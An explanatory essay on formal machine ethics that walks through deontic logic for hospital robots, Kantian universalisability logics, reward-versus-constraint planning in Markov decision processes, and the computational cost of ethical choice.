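# Formal machine ethics: its strengths and weaknesses as a way for AI to make ethical decisions at scale

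## What is formal machine ethics, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Formal machine ethics is the attempt to write ethical principles in logic, mathematics or voting rules, so that a machine can apply them and people can check the result. It is a branch of machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy whose researchers try to build machines that behave acceptably without a person deciding every case. Many of the field's standard examples come from hospitals.

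*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) describes an intensive care unit where two robots work overnight. One of them, R2, looks after a patient in extreme pain, and the drug that controls the pain is very expensive. The hospital is short of money. Suppose an administrator asks R2 to delay the dose to save some.

The hospital could have R2 call a doctor and wait for an answer. It could also train R2 on thousands of past cases that clinicians have labeled acceptable or unacceptable, so that the robot learns to reproduce their labels. Nobody would write down a rule about money and pain, and the hospital would have to test whether R2 had learned one. In the formal approach, human overseers choose an ethical code and logicians translate it into formulas. One formula means that if the code is in force, R2 ought to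 ensure that the pain medication is not late. Before R2 acts, it needs a proof that the code permits the action. There is no such proof for delaying the medication, so R2 gives the drug. If the software can't reach a verdict, the robot stops and people take over.

R2's behavior depends on the ethical code it is given. Bringsjord and colleagues also wrote out a harsher code under which R2 ought to withhold the drug, and a robot following that code would withhold it just as reliably. They did not take a side between ethical theories, but aimed to hold a robot to whichever code its overseers had picked.

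### Machine ethics and its formal branch

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguished machine ethics, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. They postponed the question of whether machines can be genuine moral agents and defined the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were.

The philosopher James Moor also distinguished "implicit" from "explicit" ethical agents, as the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) recounts. An aircraft's autopilot is an implicit agent. Its designers cared about the passengers, but nothing in its software represents an ethical idea. Formal machine ethics aims to build explicit agents, which have normative premises in their programs and use them to make decisions.

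The term "formal machine ethics" comes from Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) in *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They use it for the part of machine ethics that works with formal frameworks, which they divide into three families: logic, models of sequential decision-making, and game theory together with social choice.

The main tool of the logic family is deontic logic, which adds operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" to ordinary logic and goes back to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Some researchers instead use the event calculus, a logic that represents events and their effects over time. Others concentrate on verification, which means proving or exhaustively checking that a system meets its specification. Deontic logic gives categorical verdicts. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) treats this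 as a limitation and converts each norm into a number for the degree of compliance, which suits machines that adjust their behaviour continuously. Logic can also evaluate an action together with its purpose, as the formulas in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) do. There, the verdict "impermissible" applies to making a false promise in order to get travel money, not to the false promise alone.

The decision-model family starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the outcomes, and a reward, which is a number for how good each outcome is. A planning program searches for the way of acting that collects the most reward over time, and a reinforcement learner looks for it by trial and error. For R2, the states would record the patient's pain and the hospital's spending, and somebody would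 have to decide how many points to subtract for an hour of untreated pain. Ji and colleagues describe two ways of bringing ethics in. Some researchers design the reward by hand to favour ethical conduct, which is called ethics shaping. Others keep the ethical decision separate from the reward, which can keep a large saving from outweighing an ethical violation.

Game theory and social choice apply when a decision has to take several parties into account. Social choice is the theory of combining many people's rankings into one decision. If nurses, patients and accountants rank R2's options differently, a voting rule can turn their rankings into a choice, and mathematicians can prove properties of that rule. Ji and colleagues also include classical game theory here, along with evolutionary game theory, which studies the strategies that spread through a population when success in the game determines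 who reproduces.

### Where the principles come from

A philosopher can write a formal principle, or a machine can learn one from examples. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) introduced the classification that most of the field still uses. In a top-down design, people give the machine principles to apply. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns moral judgment from examples. A hybrid combines the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that top-down systems behave predictably, but that people rarely state their moral knowledge in enough detail for a program, so translating it can lose or distort some of it. A bottom-up system avoids this translation but needs consistently labelled data. It may also learn the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike those in its training.

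This classification cuts across the three families. A voting rule is formal and fixed in advance, but the preferences it combines come from people. A hand-designed reward is also formal, but a system may learn its behaviour from that reward. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) presents a hybrid that joins neural networks to a module that reasons with defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. People can correct these rules case by case.

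Top-down designers have mostly drawn on three ethical theories. Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes, usually the total well-being it produces, so they would weigh the patient's pain against the good the saved money could do. Deontologists judge an action by duties and rights, and a duty to relieve pain would make the delay wrong even if the money did more good elsewhere. Virtue ethicists focus on character and would ask what a compassionate nurse would do in R2's place.

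Some ethical theories are easier to program than others. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) presents consequentialism as the most straightforward starting point, which makes sense, since optimisation software already works by maximising a number. For the other theories, a programmer has to turn Kantian duties into logical constraints that keep their meaning across contexts, and virtues into priors, which are built-in leanings that steer learning towards stable good traits. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethicists have seldom tried virtue ethics, partly because it is unclear what a machine's character would be. Some philosophers, known as particularists, regard every general principle as a rough rule of thumb that cannot do justice to real situations. If they are right, the top-down project itself is flawed, and choosing a better theory will not fix it.

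### Three meanings of "scalable"

Supporters say that the formal route scales and critics say that it doesn't, and quite often they are talking about different things.

Scaling can mean making many decisions of one kind. Once the rule about pain medication exists, a hospital group can apply it at ten thousand beds every night, with the same standard for every patient. Human judgment, by comparison, is slow and in short supply. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* gives the example of ambulances that automatically choose a hospital and a route. After a large accident, waiting for a person to approve each choice could delay rescue and treatment.

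Scaling can also mean covering many domains. R2's rule doesn't help decide whether to pass a patient's records to an insurer. A new domain needs new rules and new predicates, the yes-or-no statements that a machine reasons with, such as "this action discloses private information". Bringsjord and colleagues accept this. They expect a code for hospitals to classify specific medical procedures, a code for warfare to have its own provisions, and each setting to need its own catalogue of actions. They concede that the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code at all. Allen and colleagues use the phrase "bounded morality" for a machine that behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers predicted.

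The last meaning of scaling is handling larger problems. The 2006 hospital example has two robots with one yes-or-no choice each, which makes four possible outcomes, and the paper lists all of them. Twenty such robots would make 2²⁰ outcomes, a little over a million, and each additional robot doubles the number. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, and the time needed to list every outcome grows faster than that. A better method may avoid listing them all, but Allen and colleagues warn that some central ethical principles look intractable in any case, because an action's consequences continue more or less without limit.

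A system can handle a large volume of decisions and still have trouble with their breadth. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California and had his credit card refused when he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer had treated the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home and he hadn't used the card along the way. The computer could screen large numbers of cardholders, but its criteria fitted his case badly, and a person had to hear his explanation by telephone and lift the block. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that little was at stake, but they ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

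### The claims on each side

Supporters say that a written principle can govern far more decisions than people could review, and that it leaves reasons an auditor can read. Writers in Scientific American add that robots with principles could handle situations nobody anticipated and cite those principles to justify what they did. According to *Embedded ethics*, formalisation also helps to locate where subjective judgment enters. Supporters also appeal to respect for persons. Allen and colleagues want artificial agents whose decisions honour privacy and protect individual liberty, and IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, guidance from an international association of engineers, makes human rights and dignity explicit design goals. Critics answer that there is no agreed ethical standard to write down. Moral norms also differ between cultures and change over time, as Technology and Society's *The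 Thorny Issue of Programming* stresses, and McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, cite a survey by Zoshak and Dew which concluded that Western ethical values dominate the design of artificial moral agents. Critics also say that sensible principles conflict. Henig (2015), in *Death by Robot*, imagined a care robot that must not hurt its patient, must do what she asks, and must not give medication before contacting a supervisor. The patient, in bed with two broken ribs, asks for a painkiller while the wireless connection is down, and the robot cannot keep all three rules.

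### From the logic programme to language models

In 2005, AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a symposium on machine ethics. According to Allen and colleagues, the contributions included a mechanised deontic logic, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions, and a model that learned how to apply duties in cases of informed consent. Learning from examples was therefore part of the field from the start. The hospital paper by Bringsjord and colleagues followed in May 2006, with support from a US Air Force laboratory. It stated the logical approach in its boldest form, arguing that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible.

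Military funding continued in 2014, when the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for university research on moral robots. According to RPI's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, the project's scientists worked under Paul Bello, who had co-written the hospital paper. The other two families grew over the following years. Ji and colleagues' examples of ethical decision-making in MDPs begin in 2016, and their social-choice examples include work from 2018. McKinlay and colleagues date the serious growth of research under the newer heading of "value alignment" to about 2015.

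Language models then removed one of the original reasons for formalizing ethics. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines "are unable to work directly with natural language", so nobody could simply give a robot Asimov's three laws and tell it to comply. Today a developer can give a language model a code of conduct in plain English, and the model can discuss how the code applies to a case. The survey that gave formal machine ethics its name reflects this change. In it, Ji and colleagues devote a few paragraphs to the subject and a whole chapter to learning from feedback.

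Their other main argument was about trust. A system that has passed every test so far can still fail the next one, whereas a proof holds for every case its premises cover. This argument did not depend on what machines could read, and some researchers still accept it. New logics and hybrid designs have appeared throughout 2026, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) continues the work on reinforcement learning.

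## How does a machine get from a written principle to a verdict?

A program can reach a verdict in two main ways. It can search for a proof that an action is permissible, or it can treat the choice as a numerical planning problem and calculate the best plan. (A voting rule is another option when several people's rankings have to count.) Either way, people make many ethical decisions before the program runs, and some of them are easy to miss.

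### What the robot reasons from

In the logical method of Bringsjord and colleagues, the ethical code that overseers choose can combine different theories. A hospital might use utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and deontological rules for mercy killing.

To turn the code into formulas, logicians need a vocabulary, so they also write an ontology. It lists the kinds of things the robot can reason about, such as patients, medication and moments of time, and states general truths about them. For example, if Wednesday is later than Tuesday and Tuesday is later than Monday, then Wednesday is later than Monday. Bringsjord and colleagues want the ontology to be free of ethics. The logicians also add facts about the particular workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan.

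The robot reasons from all of these formulas together. It must prove that its actions are permissible, and it must do whatever the code makes obligatory, except where obligations tie or conflict. Requiring proof of permission also rules out actions the code doesn't cover. If nobody wrote a formula about moving a patient's bed, the robot can't prove that moving it is forbidden or that it is permissible, so it stops and waits for a person. A robot that avoided only provably forbidden actions would move the bed.

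Keeping ethics out of the ontology is harder than the recipe suggests. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for Asimov's first law, under which a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. With the operator for "ought" written out in words, it looks like this:

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → x ought to see to it that ¬p))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". So the formula means that if x is a robot, y is a human and the state of affairs p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p doesn't happen. The verdict depends almost entirely on how the predicate "Injurious" is defined. A vaccination hurts, and so does bad news. Whoever writes the axioms that settle whether these count as injurious is making ethical decisions, even if the axioms are classed as ontology.

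The overseers must also be able to read the proofs. Many automated provers use resolution, a technique whose output hardly anyone can follow. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore recommend natural deduction, which uses steps familiar from human argument, such as assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving a contradiction.

### The logic of "ought"

Ordinary logic can state that R2 delays the drug, but not that it ought not to. Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, where O(P) means that P ought to be the case. Logicians can define the other moral categories from O, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains. P is permissible if ¬P is not obligatory, impermissible if ¬P is obligatory, and optional if neither P nor ¬P is obligatory.

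Besides the truths of ordinary logic, the system has two axioms:

- **K:** O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q))
- **D:** O(P) → ¬O(¬P)

Axiom K extends obligations through implications. If it ought to be the case that giving the drug implies recording the dose, and R2 ought to give the drug, then R2 ought to record the dose. Under axiom D, whatever is obligatory is also permissible, which is defined as ¬O(¬P). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* calls D "No Conflicts" because it rules out a duty to do something alongside a duty not to do it. A code with both duties makes the whole theory inconsistent. Logicians call the system KD, after its two axioms.

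There are also two rules of inference. The first, modus ponens, lets a reasoner derive Q from P and P → Q. The second lets it derive O(P) from any P that is provable without assumptions. The second rule implies, for example, that it ought to be either raining or not raining, which is strange but harmless in a hospital setting. It doesn't imply that whatever happens ought to happen, because it covers only logical truths.

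In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessarily true is true. Logicians deliberately left the parallel principle, O(P) → P, out of the logic of obligation because it would mean that everything that ought to happen does happen, so nobody could ever neglect a duty.

These rules are enough to derive a simple verdict. Suppose the hospital's code gives the robot the formula O(¬delay), meaning that the pain medication ought not to be late. By definition, delaying it is impermissible. Axiom D then yields ¬O(¬¬delay), which is the proof R2 needs that giving the drug on time is permissible.

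The formula O(¬delay) doesn't specify which of the two robots on the ward must prevent the delay. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore switch to a logic that the philosopher John Horty designed for agents and their actions. It has one operator for "this agent sees to it that P" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that P".

### Four codes for one ward

The other robot in the example, R1, looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R1 could end the life support to supply organs to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay the pain medication to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes and ranked the four possible outcomes, from best (life support is maintained and the medication is on time) to worst (life support is ended and the medication is late). They then asked whether the best outcome provably follows from each code.

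| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Does the best outcome provably follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | end life support | (no rule) | No |
| J* | end life support | delay the medication | No |
| O | (no rule) | give the medication on time | No |
| O* | maintain life support | give the medication on time | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. If O* is in force, R1 ought to maintain life support and R2 ought to give the medication on time. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet their obligations (strictly, they assume this only for a demanding class of obligations), so both robots take these actions, which together are the best outcome.

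Code O is more instructive because it fails even though nothing is wrong with its one rule. R2 behaves well under that rule, but O has no rule about R1. The best outcome therefore doesn't follow logically from the code, even though R1 might happen to leave the life support alone. A code can fail this test by leaving out a necessary rule as well as by requiring something terrible.

Bringsjord and colleagues supplied the ranking of the outcomes rather than deriving it from the logic, and it gives no weight to the five people waiting for organs. An overseer who put those five lives first would give the top rank to an outcome in which R1 ends the life support, and the same queries would no longer pick out O*. The procedure finds the code that guarantees the outcome people already want, which is useful for catching gaps like the one in O, but it can't be used to check whether they should want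 that outcome.

### A test with no list of forbidden acts

The hospital codes name particular actions and classify them. Taylor Olson argues in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that such lists are never quite finished. The rule "do not harm", for example, forbids a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient, so somebody has to add an exception for surgery, and then more for other cases. Olson would instead give the machine a single procedure for testing any proposed action.

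The procedure comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal principle of action, which in Olson's version consists of an action and its purpose. Kant's example is a man who needs money and promises to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. Kant argued that if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the maxim can't be a universal law.

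Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong here. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares several readings. On a logical reading, the practice of promising would die out, so nobody could conceive of everyone making these promises. This reading explains the problem with the promises, but it fails for violence. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry more than average at night so that she can sleep. A world where everyone does this is horrible but conceivable, because killing would still be possible. Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which the maxim defeats itself because the action would stop achieving its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. A person who wills both the maxim and the universal law is therefore willing the failure of her own plan.

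Olson turned this practical reading into a logic, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The main example has an agent, Karli, who wants money for travel and considers making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it. Her maxim becomes:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The program then generalises the maxim. It replaces Karli with "every agent" and Jan with "some agent":

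∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so in the imagined world, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The program also has three facts about Karli's world: somebody else wants travel money, a promise to repay gets a person money only if the other party believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

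The rest depends on what it means to will something. In this logic, a person who wills a thing also wills whatever follows from it and does not will its opposite. A person who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of that purpose. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Somebody else wants travel money, so in the world she wills, somebody makes a false promise.
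2. It follows that nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. It follows that a false promise to Jan would not get Karli her money, so she wills that it not work.
4. Karli also wills her own maxim, so she wills that the false promise does get her the money.
5. She can't will both, so acting on the maxim is impermissible.

The method is attractive because none of its premises contains moral vocabulary. This helps in the surgeon's case. Cutting a willing patient to save a life still works if every surgeon does it, so no contradiction appears and nobody has to write an exception.

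The third fact in the false-promise proof is far too strong, because it means that a single false promise anywhere destroys everybody's belief in promises. Karli's maxim already includes one false promise, her own. By the same rules, nobody believes her and the promise fails, so the contradiction arises without imagining a universal law, the step that was supposed to capture Kant's idea. Olson acknowledges that real promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add expressions for "most" and "few". Trust would then survive one lie but not a universal practice of lying, which is closer to what Kant had in mind.

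Olson's murder example does need the universal law. Karli considers killing a rival job candidate to hold the job securely. This works only if nobody kills Karli. Her own crime doesn't put her at risk of being killed, but she would be at risk if every candidate did the same.

In a last example, Karli considers never helping anyone so that she can have leisure time. If nobody helped anybody, she would not be alive, and she has to be alive to will anything. Kantians call the resulting duty imperfect because it requires her to help somebody at some point but doesn't specify whom or when. Olson's definition of "obligatory" keeps the purpose unchanged, so the logic derives the slightly odd conclusion that Karli ought to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. Olson's English summary leaves out this purpose, so an overseer who read only the summary would not see that the formula includes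 it.

### The facts behind a permission

The idea of a Kantian machine is older than Olson's logic. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He worried that the check might catch only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, and he considered supporting it with extra rules. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, explored commonsense reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Olson's proofs partly support Powers's worry, because Karli's maxim is consistent by itself and fails only when facts about lending and trust are added.

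Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented such a test in about 100 lines of code on top of an existing logic. The code runs in Isabelle, a theorem prover that can list the facts used in a proof. Singh's logic attaches each obligation to a context, so an obligation can lapse when the context changes. One demonstration compared lies with jokes, which both involve saying something false, but a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. Singh added the assumption that people stop believing a false statement if everyone utters it. Isabelle then proved that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

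While formalising Kant's rule, Singh also found that it was inconsistent when applied to maxims whose circumstances already contain the action and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh had not found a condition excluding such maxims in the philosophical literature and had to add one. Singh's system passed all eight tests in a comparison, while an older formalisation by the philosopher Moshe Kroy passed two and the bare logic passed none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh wrote the tests and checked the system against them while building it.

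The hospital robot R2 needs a proof that an action is permitted, so a gap in its knowledge stops it. Kantian tests, however, can let a machine proceed because it lacks a relevant fact. In Olson's logic, a maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows, so without the fact about when people believe promises, the program would permit Karli's plan. This happened in Singh's work, where Isabelle proved that someone may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. Most people want that answer, but Singh notes beside the proof that the commonsense assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition and went unused, so the system permitted the lie by default. Olson states that the method needs sufficient background knowledge, but a machine that acts on its verdicts has no obvious way to check whether its knowledge is sufficient.

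### Wording the maxim to get the answer you want

The best-known objection to Kant's test is that people can tailor their maxims to pass it. Singh, whose maxims consist of a circumstance, an act and a goal, gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." This maxim passes because, if everyone adopted it, only people named John Doe would lie, and trust would survive. One could reject it on the grounds that a person's name is morally irrelevant here, but somebody would then have to define which circumstances are relevant, which Singh lists as an unsolved limitation.

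Olson responds by leaving circumstances out of the maxim for now. In this logic, a maxim contains only an action and a purpose, so Karli can't add "when my name is Karli". The program also replaces proper names with variables, so a maxim about Jan becomes one about an unspecified person. This blocks the John Doe trick, but it also excludes circumstances that often matter. For example, breaking a promise to meet a friend is easier to justify when a child needs to go to hospital. Olson agrees that context plays a role in moral reasoning and leaves how to restore it safely for future work.

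Leaving out circumstances doesn't stop people from tailoring the description of the action. Olson points out that Karli could truthfully describe killing Jan as "destroying a collection of cells", and the maxim might then pass. Some philosophers think choosing the right description already takes moral judgment, and Olson accepts that the logic may reduce the need for built-in moral intuition without removing it.

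The test can also forbid innocent plans. Notes on Kant from Pomona College give the example of someone who plays tennis at 10 a.m. on Sunday because the courts are empty then. If everyone with that purpose did so, the courts would be full and the plan would defeat itself, just as the false promise does. The Kant scholar Henry Allison replies that the tennis plan is not a genuine maxim, because it is about a specific action and a maxim is a general policy. Even if he is right, a person or another program has to recognise genuine maxims before the logic can start, and nobody has automated that step. Singh illustrates the difficulty with a military drone deciding whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital. Before any proof can begin, something has to turn the scene into a sentence, and that sentence might leave out the hospital.

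### Ethics as a quantity

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, object to systems like the hospital robot for different reasons. They argue that people have to encode every ethical rule in advance, and that the robot can neither learn a new rule nor act sensibly when it is unsure which rule is right. They propose treating ethical choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), with states, actions, probabilities and rewards.

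In a Markov decision process (MDP), T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. An MDP also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns an action to each state, and its value is the expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t.

Abel and colleagues assume that there is a correct measure of ethical value, but that a robot can't observe it and must gather evidence about it, as with any other hidden fact. In their example, a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can take a quick route through the fire, which may destroy the robot, or a slow route around it, which gives the object time to burn. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. Fetching the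 object earns 10 points by the quick route and 6 by the slow one. Losing the robot subtracts 5 points if the person cares more about the object and 20 if the person cares more about the robot. The robot can also ask the person which matters more, which subtracts half a point.

Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask first, but this doesn't quite follow from their figures. By their calculation, the slow route is worth 5.7 points in a fire whatever the person prefers. Asking first and then choosing accordingly is worth at most 5.2 points if the person prefers the robot and 6.0 if the person prefers the object. So asking beats the slow route only if the robot already thinks it more than 62.5 percent likely that the person prefers the object. At even odds, the robot should take the slow route without asking. If the penalty for asking were a tenth of a point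 instead of half a point, asking would be better at even odds too (given little or no discounting). Whether the robot consults the person therefore depends on the size of a penalty that nobody would think of as an ethical principle.

There is also a philosophical objection to using an MDP, which adds up all the good and bad in a situation into one total. Singh points out that it is controversial whether ethical value can be added up this way. Utilitarians will usually accept it, but someone who believes in rights may not, and would want a way to keep some things out of the total.

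### Penalty or constraint

A planner can apply a written principle by treating it as a constraint. Suppose a delivery robot has two possible routes. Route A is worth 10 points but breaks a rule, for example by cutting through a ward where patients are asleep. Route B is worth 8 points and breaks no rule. The planner rules out A and chooses B, even though B is worth less.

To use a penalty, the designer subtracts some number from A's reward. If the penalty is 1, A is still worth 9 and the robot takes it. If the penalty is 2, the routes tie, and if it is more than 2, the robot takes B. With a constraint, the planner deletes A from the list before comparing routes, so the robot takes B and earns 2 points less than A would have given it.

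The two methods agree here once the penalty is large enough, but they can give different verdicts when the values change. Suppose an urgent delivery raises the value of A to 30 and leaves B at 8. A penalty of 3 worked before, but now it only reduces A to 27, so the robot goes through the ward. The constraint still removes A, so the robot chooses B and gives up 22 in value. Which result is better depends on the rule. Most people would probably want the urgent delivery to override a rule about noise, but they would not want it to override a rule against running patients over.

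A very large penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because planners multiply the penalty by the probability of a violation. With the original values, if A breaks the rule only one time in a thousand and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty is 1, so A is worth 9 and the robot takes it. A constraint that allows no chance of a violation still rules A out.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein worked out the constraint method for MDPs in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). They objected to penalties because small changes to a reward can cause large, unexpected changes in behaviour, and because using a single number for both the task and the ethics forces designers to convert one into the other. Their planner looks for the highest-value policy among those that satisfy a moral principle. Engineers can change the principle or check it (by model checking, for instance)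 without touching the route-finding code.

The simplest principle is a set of forbidden states. Let μ(s, a) stand for how often the policy expects to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. For every forbidden state f, the planner must then satisfy

T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0

The policy therefore never takes an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state. Because the planner evaluates whole policies, it can avoid forbidden states several steps ahead. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with an "ethical governor", a filter that examines only the next action. A governor could approve every turn a car makes until the car reaches a street where all the remaining options break a rule.

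They define the "price of morality" as the largest gap, over all states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the best policy that satisfies the principle. In the example with routes worth 10 and 8, it is 2. To see how large it gets, they simulated a self-driving car on three trips through a town, with a reward based on travel time. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of driving with no ethical principle.

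| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive above the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also slow down for heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Neglect duties up to a total penalty of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Neglect duties up to a total penalty of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Imitate drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

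Svegliato and colleagues present the forbidden states as a simplified divine command theory, the penalties as a theory of duties that can outweigh one another, and the imitation as virtue ethics. Yet the car that slows down for pedestrians because certain states are forbidden gives up exactly as much performance as the car that imitates cautious drivers. This is because the cautious drivers keep to the limit in light traffic and go slower in heavy traffic, which is the only behavior the forbidden states allow. In a model this small, the choice of ethical theory can matter less than the details someone fills in.

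The rows with a total penalty show that a constraint needn't be absolute. They cap the car's expected penalty over a trip, and the planner uses that allowance to save time. With a cap of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road, with a probability the planner calculates, and drives carefully after that. This satisfies the principle as written, but a driving instructor would be unlikely to accept it.

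Forbidden states have the opposite problem. Hardly any real-world action has exactly zero chance of going wrong, so a strict planner may find no policy that qualifies. In that case, Svegliato and colleagues advise reconsidering the system and perhaps loosening the principle, if that is safe. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) uses a softer condition for moral constraints, allowing a robot to follow any sequence of actions that keeps a violation sufficiently unlikely. For a moral goal, such as rescuing someone, the robot's moral policy instead picks out one action in each state. The softer condition lets the robot act when some risk is unavoidable, but somebody has to decide what probability of a violation is acceptable, so the ethics again depends on a number.

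There is a little evidence about which method is easier to use. Svegliato and colleagues asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a car obey a set of requirements. The car could commit certain minor violations at most once per trip on average, and could never drive fast among heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did the task once by editing the reward and once by filling in an ethical constraint. Every constraint produced the best permitted policy, while most of the edited rewards produced a car that broke the requirements or drove more slowly than it had to. The constraints took 24 minutes on average and the rewards took 45. Seven people is a small group, and the task suited the constraints, since a limit on the number of violations is almost exactly what the constraint software takes as input. With the reward, the experts had to search for a penalty that produced the same limit.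 The study is decent evidence that people are bad at guessing penalties, but it doesn't show that they would be good at writing constraints for requirements that are harder to count.

A constraint can refer only to what the model contains. Svegliato and colleagues mention a car whose ethical framework covers pedestrian traffic but not wildlife along the route. Such a car could satisfy its moral principle and still hit a deer, and the price of morality would not reflect the deer either. They suggest that manufacturers list such omissions in the owner's manual.

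## Does the method scale to more decisions, more domains and harder problems?

### One rule, ten thousand beds

The easiest way to scale is to repeat the same kind of decision, and machines with written rules do this very well. Once R2 has its rule about pain medication, applying it to the ten-thousandth patient takes hardly more computation than applying it to the first. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys how much computing different moral theories require. In the best case it describes for stored rules, a machine has stored the right response to every possible situation and can act in constant time, which means that finding a response takes no longer as the number of stored responses grows.

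Nobody will write a response for every possible situation, because just thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways. People write general rules instead, and these work only if the machine recognises the situations each rule covers and the rule's response is appropriate in all of them.

If the response is wrong for some patients, every copy of the robot makes the same mistake. Suppose the rule gives too large a dose to people whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, and one patient in a thousand has this problem. Across ten thousand beds, that is ten wrong doses a night, or about 3,650 a year. Human nurses might make more mistakes in total, but they make different ones, so a nurse on the next shift may notice that something is wrong, whereas another copy of the robot would choose the same dose. But once somebody finds the mistake, correcting one formula fixes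 it at every bed, which is much easier than retraining several thousand nurses. Uniform rules are therefore safer where mistakes show up quickly than where the harm is slow or hard to trace.

A stored rule also takes little computation to use because the machine doesn't compare it with the alternatives. Stenseke calls the attitude behind this "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that a rule that worked before will probably work again. If a better painkiller becomes available, a robot with last year's rule will keep giving the old one.

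### Choosing the best combination

Stenseke introduces harder problems with the example of a salad bar. A customer who rates each ingredient separately and takes all the good ones needs only one pass along the counter. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and still be horrible together. A customer who wants the best salad therefore has to rate combinations, and n ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them.

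Moral choices can have the same structure. After a flood, an emergency coordinator might have to decide whether to close a bridge, open a shelter, send out ambulances and so on. Closing the bridge may be a good idea by itself but a terrible one if the ambulances need to cross it. If any act can change the value of any other, finding the best combination of n possible acts means checking about 2ⁿ combinations.

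| Possible acts | Combinations | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |

(The figure of 37 billion years for 60 acts in Stenseke's preprint is a misprint.) A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more acts in the same time. The number of plans grows even faster if the order of the acts matters. Four acts then make 64 possible plans instead of 15, and checking all the plans for 20 acts would take about 210 years at a billion checks a second.

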